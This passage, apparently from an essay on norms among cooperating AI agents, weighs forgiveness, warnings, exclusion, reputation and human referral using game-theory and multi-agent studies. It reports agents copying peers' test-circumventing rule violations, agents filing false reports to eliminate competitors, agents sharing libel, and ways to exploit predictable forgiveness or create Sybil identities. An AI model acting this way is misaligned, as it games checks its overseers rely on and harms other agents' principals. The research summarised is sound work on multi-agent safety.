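But free messages can sometimes increase cooperation. In *Communicating Intentions in Noisy Repeated Games* (2016), Arechar, Dreber and colleagues had players send a message with each move stating what they had chosen, while the computer reversed one move in eight. When cooperating gave the partner twice what it cost the player, messages raised cooperation from 33% to 44%. When it gave the partner only 1.5 times the cost, cooperation was 21% with messages and 25% without. Most messages were honest, although the published version, *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (2017), reports that most participants lied at least occasionally. So messages can help when the sender already has a reason to cooperate and usually tells the truth. B can't assume this if A is unfamiliar, but it can check how often A's earlier statements matched the log.

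An agent can make its apology credible by making restitution before B resumes cooperation, showing B the changed instruction or code, or agreeing in advance to a harsher penalty if the breach recurs. *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* stresses that the offender itself must bear the loss. An AI agent usually spends its principal's time or money, so the apology is a better signal if the principal knows what was spent and can correct the agent. A promise also means little if the agent's next session starts without any memory of it, so the new policy has to be in the agent's lasting instructions.

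### When others can predict forgiveness

If A knows that B uses tit for two tats, it can defect in every second round and B will never retaliate. With the usual payoffs, A averages 4 points and B averages 1.5. Fudenberg and colleagues found that none of the exploitative strategies they considered was common among their players in games where cooperation was valuable. Yet one of those strategies, which defected in the first round and then played tit for two tats, would have earned slightly more than any strategy the players used. AI agents may be less restrained than these players, particularly if their developers train them to maximise a score. If many copies of one model share a forgiveness rule, an agent that works out the rule from one copy can exploit them all.

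Keeping the rule secret is a weak defence because A can learn it by experiment. Forgiving at random is safe even when A knows the rule, as long as B forgives rarely enough. If B forgives a third of defections, A earns 3 points a round by alternating between defection and cooperation, which is no more than it would earn by always cooperating. If B forgives half, A earns 3.25 by alternating.

B can also limit the damage by remembering the breaches it has forgiven. Suppose it forgives one breach in every 20 rounds and penalises any others heavily enough to deter them. An exploiter can then defect once per 20 rounds and average 3.1 points a round, compared with 4 against tit for two tats. An honest agent that errs in 2% of rounds has a 6% chance of erring more than once in 20 rounds and incurring a penalty.

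With a longer memory, B can make fewer such mistakes without letting the exploiter gain more. If B forgives five breaches in every 100 rounds, the exploiter still averages only 3.1 points, but the honest agent now has less than a 2% chance of exceeding its allowance. A could make all five defections just before it leaves, so the allowance should be smaller for agents that are new or about to leave.

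The exploiter's remaining gain disappears if B also requires restitution for each breach it can prove. An agent that defects for 5 points and then repays the 3 that B lost keeps only 2, less than it would have earned by cooperating.

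## What happens if an agent absorbs the cost and says nothing?

Penalties, explanations and repairs all take time. B can save that time by giving its 20 minutes as usual and never mentioning that A gave none. This can be the best choice if the loss is small, a dispute would take a long time and the breach is unlikely to recur. Suppose a dispute would take 5 minutes from each of the four agents, or 20 minutes in total. If A has a 5% chance of defecting in each of the next ten hours, B, C and D can expect to lose another 12 minutes between them, so the dispute would take more time than it could save them. If the chance is 50%, they can expect to lose 120 minutes, and the dispute is worthwhile even if it prevents only a fifth of the breaches.

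Silence also can't penalise an innocent agent or start a cycle of retaliation. This matters a lot when a single alarm from B's detector is wrong about half the time.

But the minutes B gives up belong to its principal. If A never contributes, B loses 320 minutes over a 40-hour week, more than five hours. The principal might accept this, since B still ends each hour with more than it would have without the norm, but it can't accept or refuse a loss it never hears about. The principal could set an allowance, such as 16 minutes a week, below which B may let a breach pass.

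### One defector is affordable, two are not

In the test-suite group, if one agent defects, the other three are still better off than they would be without the norm. If a second defects, the remaining two get 16 minutes each instead of 20, so they would do better to stop contributing. Full contributors do better than they would without a norm only if their number, multiplied by the return on each minute, is greater than 1. With a return of 0.4, that takes three of them. B, C and D can therefore absorb A's defection indefinitely if none of them follows A's example, but the main risk of saying nothing is that one of them will.

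### How people respond when others stop contributing

In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) measured how much people's contributions depend on what others contribute. They had 44 students in Zurich play a public goods game once, with the same payoffs as in the test-suite example. Each student filled in a table stating how many of 20 tokens they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three members of their group. One randomly chosen member of each group then had to give the amount their table specified, so the students had a reason to answer honestly.

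Half of the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Another 13 gave nothing whatever the others did. Six raised their contributions until the others gave about half their tokens, then lowered them again, and three fitted none of these patterns. Only four of the 22 conditional cooperators matched the others exactly. Most tended to give a little less, and Fischbacher and colleagues predicted that this would make contributions spiral downwards in repeated games.

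Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, tested that prediction with 140 participants, who filled in the same kind of table and also played ten rounds in changing groups. Contributions fell in all six sessions. The average table came to about 1 token plus 0.425 times the others' average contribution. If four people with that table started at 20 tokens each and expected each round to repeat the last, they would give 9.5 in the second round, 5.0 in the third and 3.1 in the fourth. The real decline was slower, because people adjusted their expectations gradually and gave more than their tables predicted. Simulations showed that contributions would decline even in a group with no free-riders if its members only partly matched one another.

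Later work has found broadly similar types of people, although *The sophistication of conditional cooperators* (Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy, 2022) classes only about a quarter of participants as "strong" conditional cooperators. *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* finds that few people cooperate conditionally in every game, and that people do so more often when defecting would gain them less and harm the other player more. A norm should therefore survive an unanswered breach better if breaking it saves the defector 2 minutes than if it saves 12.

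### Can one steady contributor stop the decline?

Suppose A gives nothing from the first hour on, while B, C and D are perfect conditional cooperators, each giving the average of what the other three gave in the previous hour. Their contributions shrink by a third every hour. If B instead gives 20 minutes whatever happens, C and D settle at 10 minutes each.

| Hour | B, C and D all match the others | C and D match, B always gives 20 |
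|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 each | C and D give 20 each |
| 2 | 13.3 each | 13.3 each |
| 3 | 8.9 each | 11.1 each |
| 4 | 5.9 each | 10.4 each |
| 5 | 4.0 each | 10.1 each |

B can do the group some good by absorbing the cost, and there is evidence that people respond to such an example. *Suckers or Saviors?* (Weber and Murnighan, 2008) re-analysed 35 six-round games among groups of four. In nine of them, at least one person contributed in every round. The other members of those groups contributed in 1.96 of the last four rounds on average, compared with 1.34 in groups without such a person. Cooperative groups may simply make it easier to contribute every time, so Weber and Murnighan also ran experiments in which they controlled whether a group had a steady contributor. Having one made the other members contribute more.

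Steady contributors in the six-round games earned $7.45 on average, while members of groups without one earned $5.93. B would do worse because the test suite has a lower return. In those games, a player could keep $0.60 or give everyone in the group $0.40, a return of two-thirds, so two contributors out of four would each earn more than if nobody gave. With that return, B would end each hour with about 27 minutes once C and D had settled at 10. With the test suite's return of 0.4, B would end with 16, less than if the norm had collapsed, so its principal would lose time keeping up a norm that benefits everyone else.

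Others can also exploit a steady contributor. Weber and Murnighan cite older two-person experiments in which people took advantage of a partner who always cooperated. In one, players tended to stop cooperating once they realised that nothing would provoke their partner.

### How violations spread among AI agents

Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents to test whether they also follow a bad example, and fixed the design and analysis of each experiment before running it. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass, and was told not to get around the test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or stop and report the fault. Agents in teams could also open a record of their teammates' work, which in most experiments labelled each submission as accepted or rejected. An automatic check usually assigned these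 labels, and it accepted any code that passed the tests, even if the code broke the rule.

Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted violation, 94% broke the rule themselves, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even a single accepted violation in the record raised the rate of rule-breaking from 9% to 86% for OpenAI's gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% for its gpt-5.6-terra.

Rejecting a violation did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted violation, and 68% still did so when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the offender. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 violations, and 34% of the agents who then saw them broke the rule anyway. If a group only marks A's entry in the log as a breach, C may therefore still copy it.

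Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may take acceptance as permission, and some cited it in their written reasoning. The record also shows agents a method that works. This second explanation applies less to the test-suite group, because no agent needs an example of how to skip maintenance. Skipping that no one objects to may therefore spread more slowly than these violations did.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent broke the rule in every round, while 64 planted honest agents followed it. In some networks the honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, and in others they stayed silent, much as B does when it absorbs the cost. When they stayed silent, the share of agents breaking the rule rose from 11% in the first round after the planted violation to 30% three rounds later. When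 they warned the others, the share was 12% after three rounds.

A quarter of each network set a good example, but without warnings this didn't stop the spread. The example may even have encouraged the spread, because everyone could see that the honest code failed. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents who saw six honest teammates fail the test broke the rule, while none of those who saw an empty record did. Similarly, C might notice that B has kept to the norm and ended the hour 20 minutes behind A.

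How long the influence lasts is less clear. Agents who had seen an accepted violation and were still in the same conversation broke the rule on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents who had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, most of the difference disappeared. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem.

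### What a warning can change

The warnings named the faulty test and restated the rule. In a team with one violator and no labels in the record, 61 of 80 agents broke the rule when nobody warned them, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two. C and D should therefore not stay silent just because B has already spoken. If three copies of one model each punish A, the combined punishment will be far too large, but if each posts a reminder, they waste at most a few minutes.

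Warnings were much less effective once the violation had been accepted. After the same warning, 20% of agents broke the rule if the record left the violation unlabelled, and 82% did if the record marked it as accepted. B should therefore speak before the log records the hour as settled. If it is too late for that, correcting the entry should help somewhat, as reversing the acceptance did.

Where an agent puts its warning may also matter. A message in the team chat cut violations from 54 of 84 agents to 18, but a note that an honest agent left above its own code in the record made almost no difference, with violations going from 81 of 84 to 78. Only the note appeared in a record that had accepted the violation, so acceptance could explain much of this gap.

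Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never broke the rule, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted violation. Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested copied violations, as did two open models. But Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that an earlier Claude model often copied violations and that one of OpenAI's models almost never did. A developer can't infer from one study's ranking how a model will behave in another setting.

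Vaid planted the first violation in most of the experiments, so the results are little help in estimating how often one would arise in practice. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and about four-fifths of the agents ran on a single model, gpt-5.6-luna. The violations also took nothing from the other agents, whereas A's defection takes eight minutes from each of them. Conditional cooperators who resent that loss would have another reason to follow A in defecting.

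*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) reports a separate experiment that found a smaller benefit from speaking. The researchers gave similar problems to 420 teams of three agents, each with a fourth teammate whose messages they controlled. This teammate either said it had broken the rule, said it had left the faulty test failing and had reported it, or said nothing.

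| Agents that broke the rule | Teammate silent | Teammate reports honestly | Teammate admits a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven models | 62.9% | 55.7% | 66.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.3% | 45.0% | 98.3% |
| Teams of mixed models | 60.0% | 65.0% | 71.7% |

The averages changed little because several models always or never broke the rule, whatever the teammate said. Others, such as Kimi K3, had often broken it before the message arrived. DeepSeek's agents were usually still undecided, and the message had a large effect on them. In the 60 teams of mixed models, which Ozer and colleagues treat as exploratory, the honest message didn't help. Their test was milder than Vaid's because the teammate described only its own conduct and didn't tell the others what the rule required.

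Left to themselves, the agents rarely spoke up. In the 140 teams where a teammate admitted a violation, most agents read the admission, but only two replied by urging the teammate to disclose it. Their instructions told them not to discuss their tasks, which probably explains some of this silence. The Claude models usually told the user instead.

### Declining to punish without staying silent

B may give up some deterrence by letting A off without a penalty. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested deterrence in twelve models acting as purchasing assistants under an environmental rule. News that a peer company had been fined greatly increased compliance in several models, in one from 8% to 92%. News that a peer had escaped an audit significantly reduced compliance in only two. So letting A off doesn't necessarily lead other agents to defect.

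Staying silent creates a different problem, because C and D may take A's breach for accepted practice. B can prevent this without punishing anyone, for example by writing, "A's 20 minutes are missing from this hour's log. The rule is still 20 minutes each." Like a query, this message accuses nobody, so one alarm is enough to justify sending it. B can still forgive A afterwards.

Suppose the message takes B one minute. If C follows A's example, B loses another 8 minutes in the next hour, so the message is worth sending if it lowers the chance of C doing so by more than 12.5 percentage points. One warning lowered the rate of violations by 61 points in Vaid's teams, and a quarter of that effect would be enough. Unlike a penalty that takes a lot of B's time, a warning can therefore be worthwhile for B within the hour, even if A never contributes again.

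Cattle ranchers in Shasta County, California, had much the same custom in the 1980s. They expected one another to tolerate minor damage from a neighbour's stray animals, partly because their own might stray next. But they also expected whoever found the animals to phone the owner, who would apologise and come to fetch them.

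## When should a defector be excluded, and on whose report?

When a defector ignores warnings and milder sanctions, the other agents may want to stop working with it. B can refuse to deal with A without anyone's consent, for example by no longer reviewing A's code. If B has misjudged A, C and D can still work with A. B can also warn C and D against working with A, but A may then lose three partners on B's word alone. The group can also remove A from the shared repository. The test suite saves A time by catching faults in its code, and only removal ends that benefit, because B cannot stop the suite from catching them.

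### Who gains from a removal

In the test-suite group, B, C and D are still at 24 minutes each after A is removed, so removing A helps them only if it deters other defections.

Suppose instead that the agents' work produces something they have to divide, such as time on a test server. The total is 1.6 times what they contribute, and each member gets an equal share. While A stays and gives nothing, B, C and D each get 1.6 × 60 ÷ 4 = 24 minutes. Once they remove A, they each get 1.6 × 60 ÷ 3 = 32, as much as if A had never defected.

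In Ye and Steinhardt's marketing simulation, removing any competitor leaves more votes for the rest. If all 64 simulated users vote, cutting the field from 16 agents to 15 raises the average from 4 votes per agent to 4.27.

| How members benefit | Each remaining member's gain from removing a defector | From removing a compliant agent |
|---|---|---|
| Each minute given saves every member 0.4 minutes | 0 | −8 minutes an hour |
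| Members divide 1.6 times the total | +8 minutes an hour | 0 |
| 16 agents compete for 64 votes | +0.27 votes a round | +0.27 votes a round |

In the test-suite group, an accuser would lose time if it got a compliant agent removed, which is another reason to trust its report. If members divide the output, they have a reason to accuse defectors but little reason to protect compliant members. In the market, an agent's reports are not evidence of defection if it reports compliant rivals as often as defecting ones.

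Exclusion is also an inefficient deterrent for the test-suite group. A gains 12 minutes by defecting for an hour and loses 12 for each hour it is locked out. With B's detector, a lockout has to last about 71 minutes to deter A. If A would otherwise have gone back to contributing, B, C and D together lose 28 minutes during the lockout, whereas a targeted penalty with the same effect takes them only 5. Exclusion therefore makes most sense for an agent that penalties have failed to reform, because the others lose no contributions by excluding it.

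### Voting people out

*Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2005) tested removal with 128 students in groups of 16. Each student received 10 experimental dollars per period for 15 periods, and every dollar contributed paid 0.2 dollars to each member. As in the test-suite group, members gained nothing directly by removing a free-rider.

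After every period but the last, members could vote to expel one another. If at least half voted against someone, that person spent the remaining periods in a second group with half the income, and everyone who voted for the expulsion paid 25 cents. Members also saw how many votes each person had received, so even a failed vote could serve as a warning.

Without expulsion, contributions fell from 67% of income in the first period to 8% in the last. When the same groups could expel members, contributions started at 83% and reached about 98% by period 12. Average earnings were higher in each of the 12 games with expulsion than in any of the four without it, even counting expelled members.

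Groups that had first played without expulsion removed 4.5 members on average, and groups that started with it removed 2.25. Everyone they expelled was the lowest or second-lowest contributor. A few people voted to expel high contributors but never gathered enough votes, so the vote threshold prevented a form of antisocial punishment. Most low contributors gave more after receiving votes and so avoided expulsion.

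The voting fee was a small part of what members gave up when they expelled people. The people they expelled contributed just over $6 on average in their final period in the group. If they had stayed and kept contributing that much, each remaining member would have received $1.20 more per period.

Contributions fell sharply in the last period, when nobody could be expelled. Cinyabuguma and colleagues suspect that the constant threat had kept members from learning to trust one another. An agent about to leave a group likewise has little to fear from exclusion. In a follow-up experiment, *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment*, players could vote to expel others only after round 5 of 15. In one version they could also vote on punishments after round 10, and the threat of punishment raised contributions in the rounds before that vote.

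### Gossip and short exclusions

A shorter exclusion can also work. In *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups* (Feinberg, Willer and Schultz, 2014), 216 people played three games of six rounds each, in groups of four that changed every round. Players could contribute up to 10 points per round, and the computer doubled the group's contributions and divided them equally. In the second game, each player could send a note about one partner to the partner's next group. In the third, the next group could also exclude one member for a round with two votes.

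| Game | Average total contribution, out of 60 points | Trend over six rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 17.54 | Fell |
| Gossip | 29.79 | Fell |
| Gossip and exclusion | 42.89 | Rose |

Gossip alone increased contributions but didn't stop them from falling. Feinberg and colleagues suggest that people who learned of a selfish partner feared exploitation and gave less. When they could exclude that partner, they could keep contributing.

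When a group excluded someone, the computer multiplied contributions by 1.5 instead of 2, so each point still returned half a point to every player. Exclusion therefore brought no direct gain either, and it lowered earnings in the early rounds. But by round 5, individual players earned more in this game than in the other two, and by round 6 whole groups did too.

Players who returned after an exclusion gave 2.86 points more than before, while the others gave only 0.26 more over the same period. Part of this difference may be because low contributors had more room to improve, but the returning players did become useful members again. The people Cinyabuguma's groups expelled for good soon stopped contributing, because there were too few of them to gain from it.

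The notes were fairly reliable. Players sent them more than 80% of the times they could, mostly about people who had given little, and no group excluded its top contributor. But players had little to gain by lying, much less than a rival in a market would, because they would not meet the person they wrote about again in that game.

### Why reputation should not punish a just refusal

When agents rarely meet the same partner twice, they can rely on reputation instead of their own experience. *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) models this by giving each player an image score that starts at 0, rises by 1 when the player helps someone and falls by 1 when the player refuses. Each player helps only those whose score is at least some threshold *k*.

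In a simulation with 100 players, where helping took 0.1 points from the helper and gave the recipient 1, the whole population settled on *k* = 0 within 166 generations, a strategy of helping newcomers and anyone who had helped at least as often as they had refused. When strategies could also mutate, cooperation repeatedly rose and fell. Players who helped everyone gradually replaced the more selective ones, and defectors then exploited these indiscriminate helpers.

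Nowak and Sigmund show that cooperation can last only if the probability of knowing a recipient's score is greater than the helper's loss divided by the recipient's gain. For example, if a code review takes the reviewer 10 minutes and saves the author 30, agents must know one another's scores more than a third of the time. Some language models can follow the reasoning behind this. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), a DeepSeek model cooperated because it expected to lose more in later rounds from a bad reputation than it would gain now by defecting.

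But image scoring lowers an agent's score for every refusal, including a refusal to help a defector. Suppose all four agents start at 0 and A refuses to review C's code for no good reason. The table compares image scoring with a standing rule, under which refusing to help a member in bad standing does not lower an agent's own standing.

| Event | Image score | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses to help C | A falls to −1 | A loses good standing |
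| B refuses to help A | B falls to −1 | B keeps good standing |
| B asks D for help | D refuses and falls to −1 | D helps |

With image scoring, B loses D's help because it refused to help a defector, and D's score then drops too. B could have protected its own score by helping A, so image scoring can discourage the refusals meant to deter A from defecting. A standing rule removes this problem. Contrite tit for tat applies the same idea between two players.

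A standing rule requires more information, though. To judge B fairly, D has to know that A was in bad standing when B refused. If D never saw how A treated C, B looks like the defector to D. An agent that refuses to deal with another should therefore write its reason in the shared log and cite the entry that justifies the refusal.

Developers can test which rule an agent applies. The prompts in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) tell a model what it previously thought of a recipient and whether a donor has now helped that recipient, then ask for its opinion of the donor. An agent that condemns the donor for refusing to help a known defector is probably judging by something like image scoring.

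### Cheap new identities

An agent can escape any bad reputation if it can return under a new name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models this with a large population whose members meet at random. Two cooperators get 1 point each, two defectors get 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while its partner loses 1. In each round, a fraction *α* of the players leave and newcomers replace them.

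If names are permanent, players can follow a standing rule. They cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule in the last round, and defect against anyone who broke it. A defection that the rule requires doesn't count as a breach. Almost everyone then cooperates, apart from occasional mistakes.

If new names are free, a player can defect and come back as a newcomer with whom everyone cooperates. The group can prevent this only by making a new name less valuable than an established one. In Friedman and Resnick's solution, newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with established members who sometimes defect against them. The average payoff per round is then close to

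1 − *α*/(2 − *α*).

If a tenth of the players leave each round, the group loses about 5% of the gains from cooperation. If a fifth leave, it loses 11%. Friedman and Resnick prove that when the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does substantially better. Honest newcomers have to bear some of this loss because nobody can distinguish them from returning defectors.

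AI agents can already acquire new names very cheaply. ERC-8004 is a standard for public blockchain registries where agents can register and receive ratings. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined ERC-8004 records on three blockchains up to May 2026 and found many signs of Sybil attacks, in which one operator pretends to be many.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
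|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid rating once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

MoltBook seems to have a similar problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind its more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly one for every 88.

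Exclusion is therefore weaker when agents can easily get new names. A removed defector can return under a new name, and a single accuser can pose as several witnesses or voters. Requiring half the members to agree worked well in Cinyabuguma's experiment, where each person had one vote, but it gives no protection if one principal controls half the members.

One remedy is to give all of a principal's agents one shared record and one vote. For markets where principals want to stay anonymous, Friedman and Resnick propose identifiers that each person can obtain only once. An authority checks that the applicant has never had one, then signs the new identifier without seeing it, much as someone could sign a slip of paper through a sealed, carbon-lined envelope. Other members can verify the signature, but the authority can't tell which identifier belongs to whom.

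Another remedy is to base ratings on something harder to fake than a review. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) calculate a seller's rating from past payments that link it to sellers the buyer already trusts. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers' ratings, manipulation cost 20% of those buyers' total spending. *AgentValve* (2026) limits how much trust can flow from honest agents to a cluster of unknown ones, so an attacker gains nothing by adding fake agents to the cluster.

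### Terms for coming back

If agents can easily change names, a group can't make re-entry much harder for a known defector than entry is for a newcomer, because the defector will apply as a newcomer under a new name. Friedman and Resnick discuss fees and deposits that would discourage this, but they warn that a fee high enough to deter rich members may keep poor ones out. Agents can avoid part of this problem by giving up time instead of money, the same thing they would save by defecting.

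Suppose each new member of the test-suite group does 15 extra minutes of maintenance as a deposit, which the group credits back when the agent leaves in good standing. If the group catches A defecting, A can make restitution and accept a small fine, losing just over 14 minutes in total. If A takes a new name instead, it forfeits its 15 minutes and has to put down another deposit, so it does slightly better by returning under its own name. An honest newcomer eventually gets its deposit back.

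Once A has also changed the policy that led to the breach, the group can readmit it after a short exclusion, as in Feinberg's game, and exclude it for longer if it defects again. If records are tied to the principal, the group can be stricter with returning defectors and more welcoming to real newcomers.

### False reports against competitors

Reports are most dangerous when agents compete and one report is enough for removal. Ye and Steinhardt studied such reports in three simulated environments, each lasting up to 15 rounds:

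- In marketing, 16 to 64 agents advertise different products and compete for users' votes.
- In the chatbot environment, pairs of agents answer the same request and five simulated users choose the better answer.
- In fishing, 4 to 20 agents each take up to 100 fish a round from a lake that starts with 3,000. The stock regrows, but the fishery collapses if fewer than 100 fish remain.

Bad agents made up half of each population. The researchers created some of them by training a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments, and trained the matching good agents on good advice and secure code. They instructed other bad agents to win at all costs, sometimes adding a hint about abusing reports or an explicit order to abuse them.

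At first, any report removed its target permanently. In marketing and the chatbot environment, the specially trained bad agents filed many false reports, and good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones. Some bad agents wrote in their reasoning that a report could eliminate a competitor, although nobody had trained or told them to use reports this way.

In fishing, the same kind of agent filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to incentives, because agents sharing a lake benefit most from removing those who overfish. But that incentive did not keep agents instructed to win at all costs honest, and they filed so many false reports that most agents were gone within three rounds.

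### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt then compared this naive mechanism with four others. In all four, a small language model checks the target's last three rounds and removes the target if it finds a clear violation.

| Mechanism | Effect of a report | Effect on the reporter if the check rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Removes the target without a check | – |
| Checked | Triggers a check | None |
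| Backfire | Triggers a check | Removal |
| RepVote | Adds the reporter's reliability to the target's suspicion score, which triggers a check at 2/3 | Lower reliability |
| EscRepVote | Same as RepVote | Lower reliability, with a larger penalty each time |

An agent with *v* valid and *f* false reports has a reliability of

(2 + *v*) ÷ (3 + *v* + penalty).

The penalty is *f* in RepVote and 3 × (1 + 2 + … + *f*) in EscRepVote. The constants have the same effect as starting each agent with two valid reports and one false one, so a new agent has a reliability of 2/3 and its first report is enough to trigger a check.

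Suppose an agent has filed 10 valid and 10 false reports. RepVote gives it a reliability of 12/23, or 0.52. In EscRepVote, the penalty is 3 × 55 = 165, and the reliability is 12/178, or 0.07. The difference matters because an agent can try to hide false reports among valid ones. If it filed 300 reports, it could keep a reliability of at least 2/3 with 100 false ones in RepVote, but with only 9 in EscRepVote.

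The researchers scored each mechanism by comparing the share of norm violators it removed with the share of compliant agents it removed by mistake. A score of 1 means the mechanism did no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better.

| Environment and type of bad agent | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing: trained on harmful data | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | **2.76** |
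| Marketing: told to win | 1.97 | **3.38** | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing: hint to abuse reports | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | **2.43** |
| Marketing: told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | **3.00** | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbot: trained on harmful data | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | **2.39** |
| Chatbot: told to win | 2.18 | **5.07** | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbot: hint to abuse reports | 1.05 | 2.15 | **5.80** | 3.16 | 4.16 |
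| Chatbot: told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | **6.83** | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishing: trained on harmful data | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | **7.65** | 4.47 |
| Fishing: told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | **1.91** |
| Fishing: hint to abuse reports | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishing: told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | **2.45** | 1.56 | 2.23 |

No mechanism was best in every setting. Backfire did very well when bad agents were instructed to abuse reports, because their own false reports got them removed. But it also removed honest agents that made a mistake, and in one setting it did worse than chance. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and never scored below 1.77, so it is the safest choice for a group that doesn't know what kind of bad agents it will face. In eight settings, it also needed less checking than Checked.

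EscRepVote gives less weight to an agent's later reports after it files a false one, but never removes the agent for it. This is sensible when the report may have been an honest mistake, but it is too harsh over a long period. An honest agent that is wrong in 5% of its reports has a reliability of 0.68 after 100 reports but only 0.38 after 400. A run of 15 rounds is too short to reveal this problem. A group that lasts for months should let old false reports expire.

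The agents in these simulations also could not return under new names. If they could, an agent whose reliability had fallen to 0.07 would start again at 2/3. Where agents can easily take new names, a new agent should start below 2/3, so that its report needs support from an established member.

The simulations also treated every agent as either good or bad, and they didn't test attacks on the language model that checks reports. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), which used less controlled conditions, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents with email and chat accounts misbehave. The agents shared libellous claims with one another and were vulnerable to people posing as someone else. A group should therefore verify who sent a report as well as what it claims.

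Ye and Steinhardt used only permanent removal, but suggest that future systems try temporary suspension or limits on how often an agent can act. These penalties would do less harm to a wrongly accused agent, though they might also deter less. In the test-suite group, during a mistaken lockout, A loses 12 minutes an hour and the other agents lose 24 combined. Ending the lockout after one hour instead of after a 40-hour week would save the four agents 1,404 minutes in total.

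## When should an agent leave the response to humans?

So far B, C and D have chosen their own penalties. They could instead give the evidence to the people they work for and let those people decide. The case for always doing this has four premises:

1. A sanction uses the resources of the punisher's principal and harms the principal of the agent it punishes.
2. An agent has no authority over its peers.
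3. Copies of one model repeat one another's errors.
4. A sanction can be hard to reverse.

The conclusion is that deployed agents should report defections and never punish them. All four premises are largely true, but they allow agents to do more than this conclusion does.

### Whose resources, and whose permission?

If B spends 5 minutes to take 15 minutes from A, B's principal loses the 5 and A's principal loses the 15. B's principal wanted an agent to write code and may not want a quarrel with another company. A's principal may have done nothing wrong, and if B acts on a single alarm, there is about an even chance that A has done nothing wrong either.

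But doing nothing also uses B's principal's resources. If A defects every hour, B loses 8 minutes an hour, and many principals would spend 5 minutes to stop that. So B needs its principal's permission, which the principal could give once for all similar cases.

But B's principal cannot give permission for A's principal. B can stop reviewing A's code without A's consent if nobody promised A those reviews. Moving A's jobs to the back of the test queue requires more authority, because A's principal has as much right to the queue as B's does.

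One objection is that some settings have no common authority to turn to. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, sorts deployments into three tiers by how much governance the agents share. The last column applies these tiers to B.

| Tier | Who governs | Who could authorise B to punish A |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation governs every agent | That organisation |
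| Federated | Several organisations share an environment under agreed rules | The organisations together, through those rules |
| Open | No central authority | Nobody, unless A's principal has agreed to it |

The test-suite group is federated. In an open environment, leaving the matter to humans may only mean that B tells its own principal, who has no power over A. People without a shared authority do punish one another, as the Turkana do, but their peers can hold them to account for punishing badly. If an AI agent punishes badly, its principal bears the consequences, so the agent has less justification for acting alone.

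The Gradient Institute makes no policy recommendations, but it advises organisations to identify each system's tier, choose controls to suit it, decide whether to deploy at all, and recognise the limits of their own control. Those limits are a good reason for the four principals in the test-suite group to agree on penalties before the agents start work, since none of them can legitimately impose one alone afterwards.

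### Errors that repeat and errors that last

Suppose one model runs in 1,000 groups like this one, and a change in the log format makes every copy misread a compliant agent's entry. If the copies punish, 1,000 innocent agents lose 15 minutes each, or 250 hours in total, and the punishers lose another 83 hours. If the copies report instead, and one person receives all the reports, that person may notice the same fault in the first ten and dismiss the rest.

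In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson warns that when one copy of a model starts to misbehave in some situation, other copies are likely to follow. He recommends always using a different model to monitor a group of agents, ideally one from a different family. The same advice applies to human reviewers who ask a model to summarise the evidence, because another copy of B's model may repeat B's mistake.

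The group can sometimes easily reverse a sanction, for example by moving A's jobs back up the queue. But it cannot undo a deadline that A missed in the meantime, or make everyone who read a false accusation forget it. Waiting can also do permanent harm, for example if A is deleting shared files. The fourth premise is therefore a good argument against permanent penalties, but not against a temporary hold that prevents worse damage.

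### How long can the group wait?

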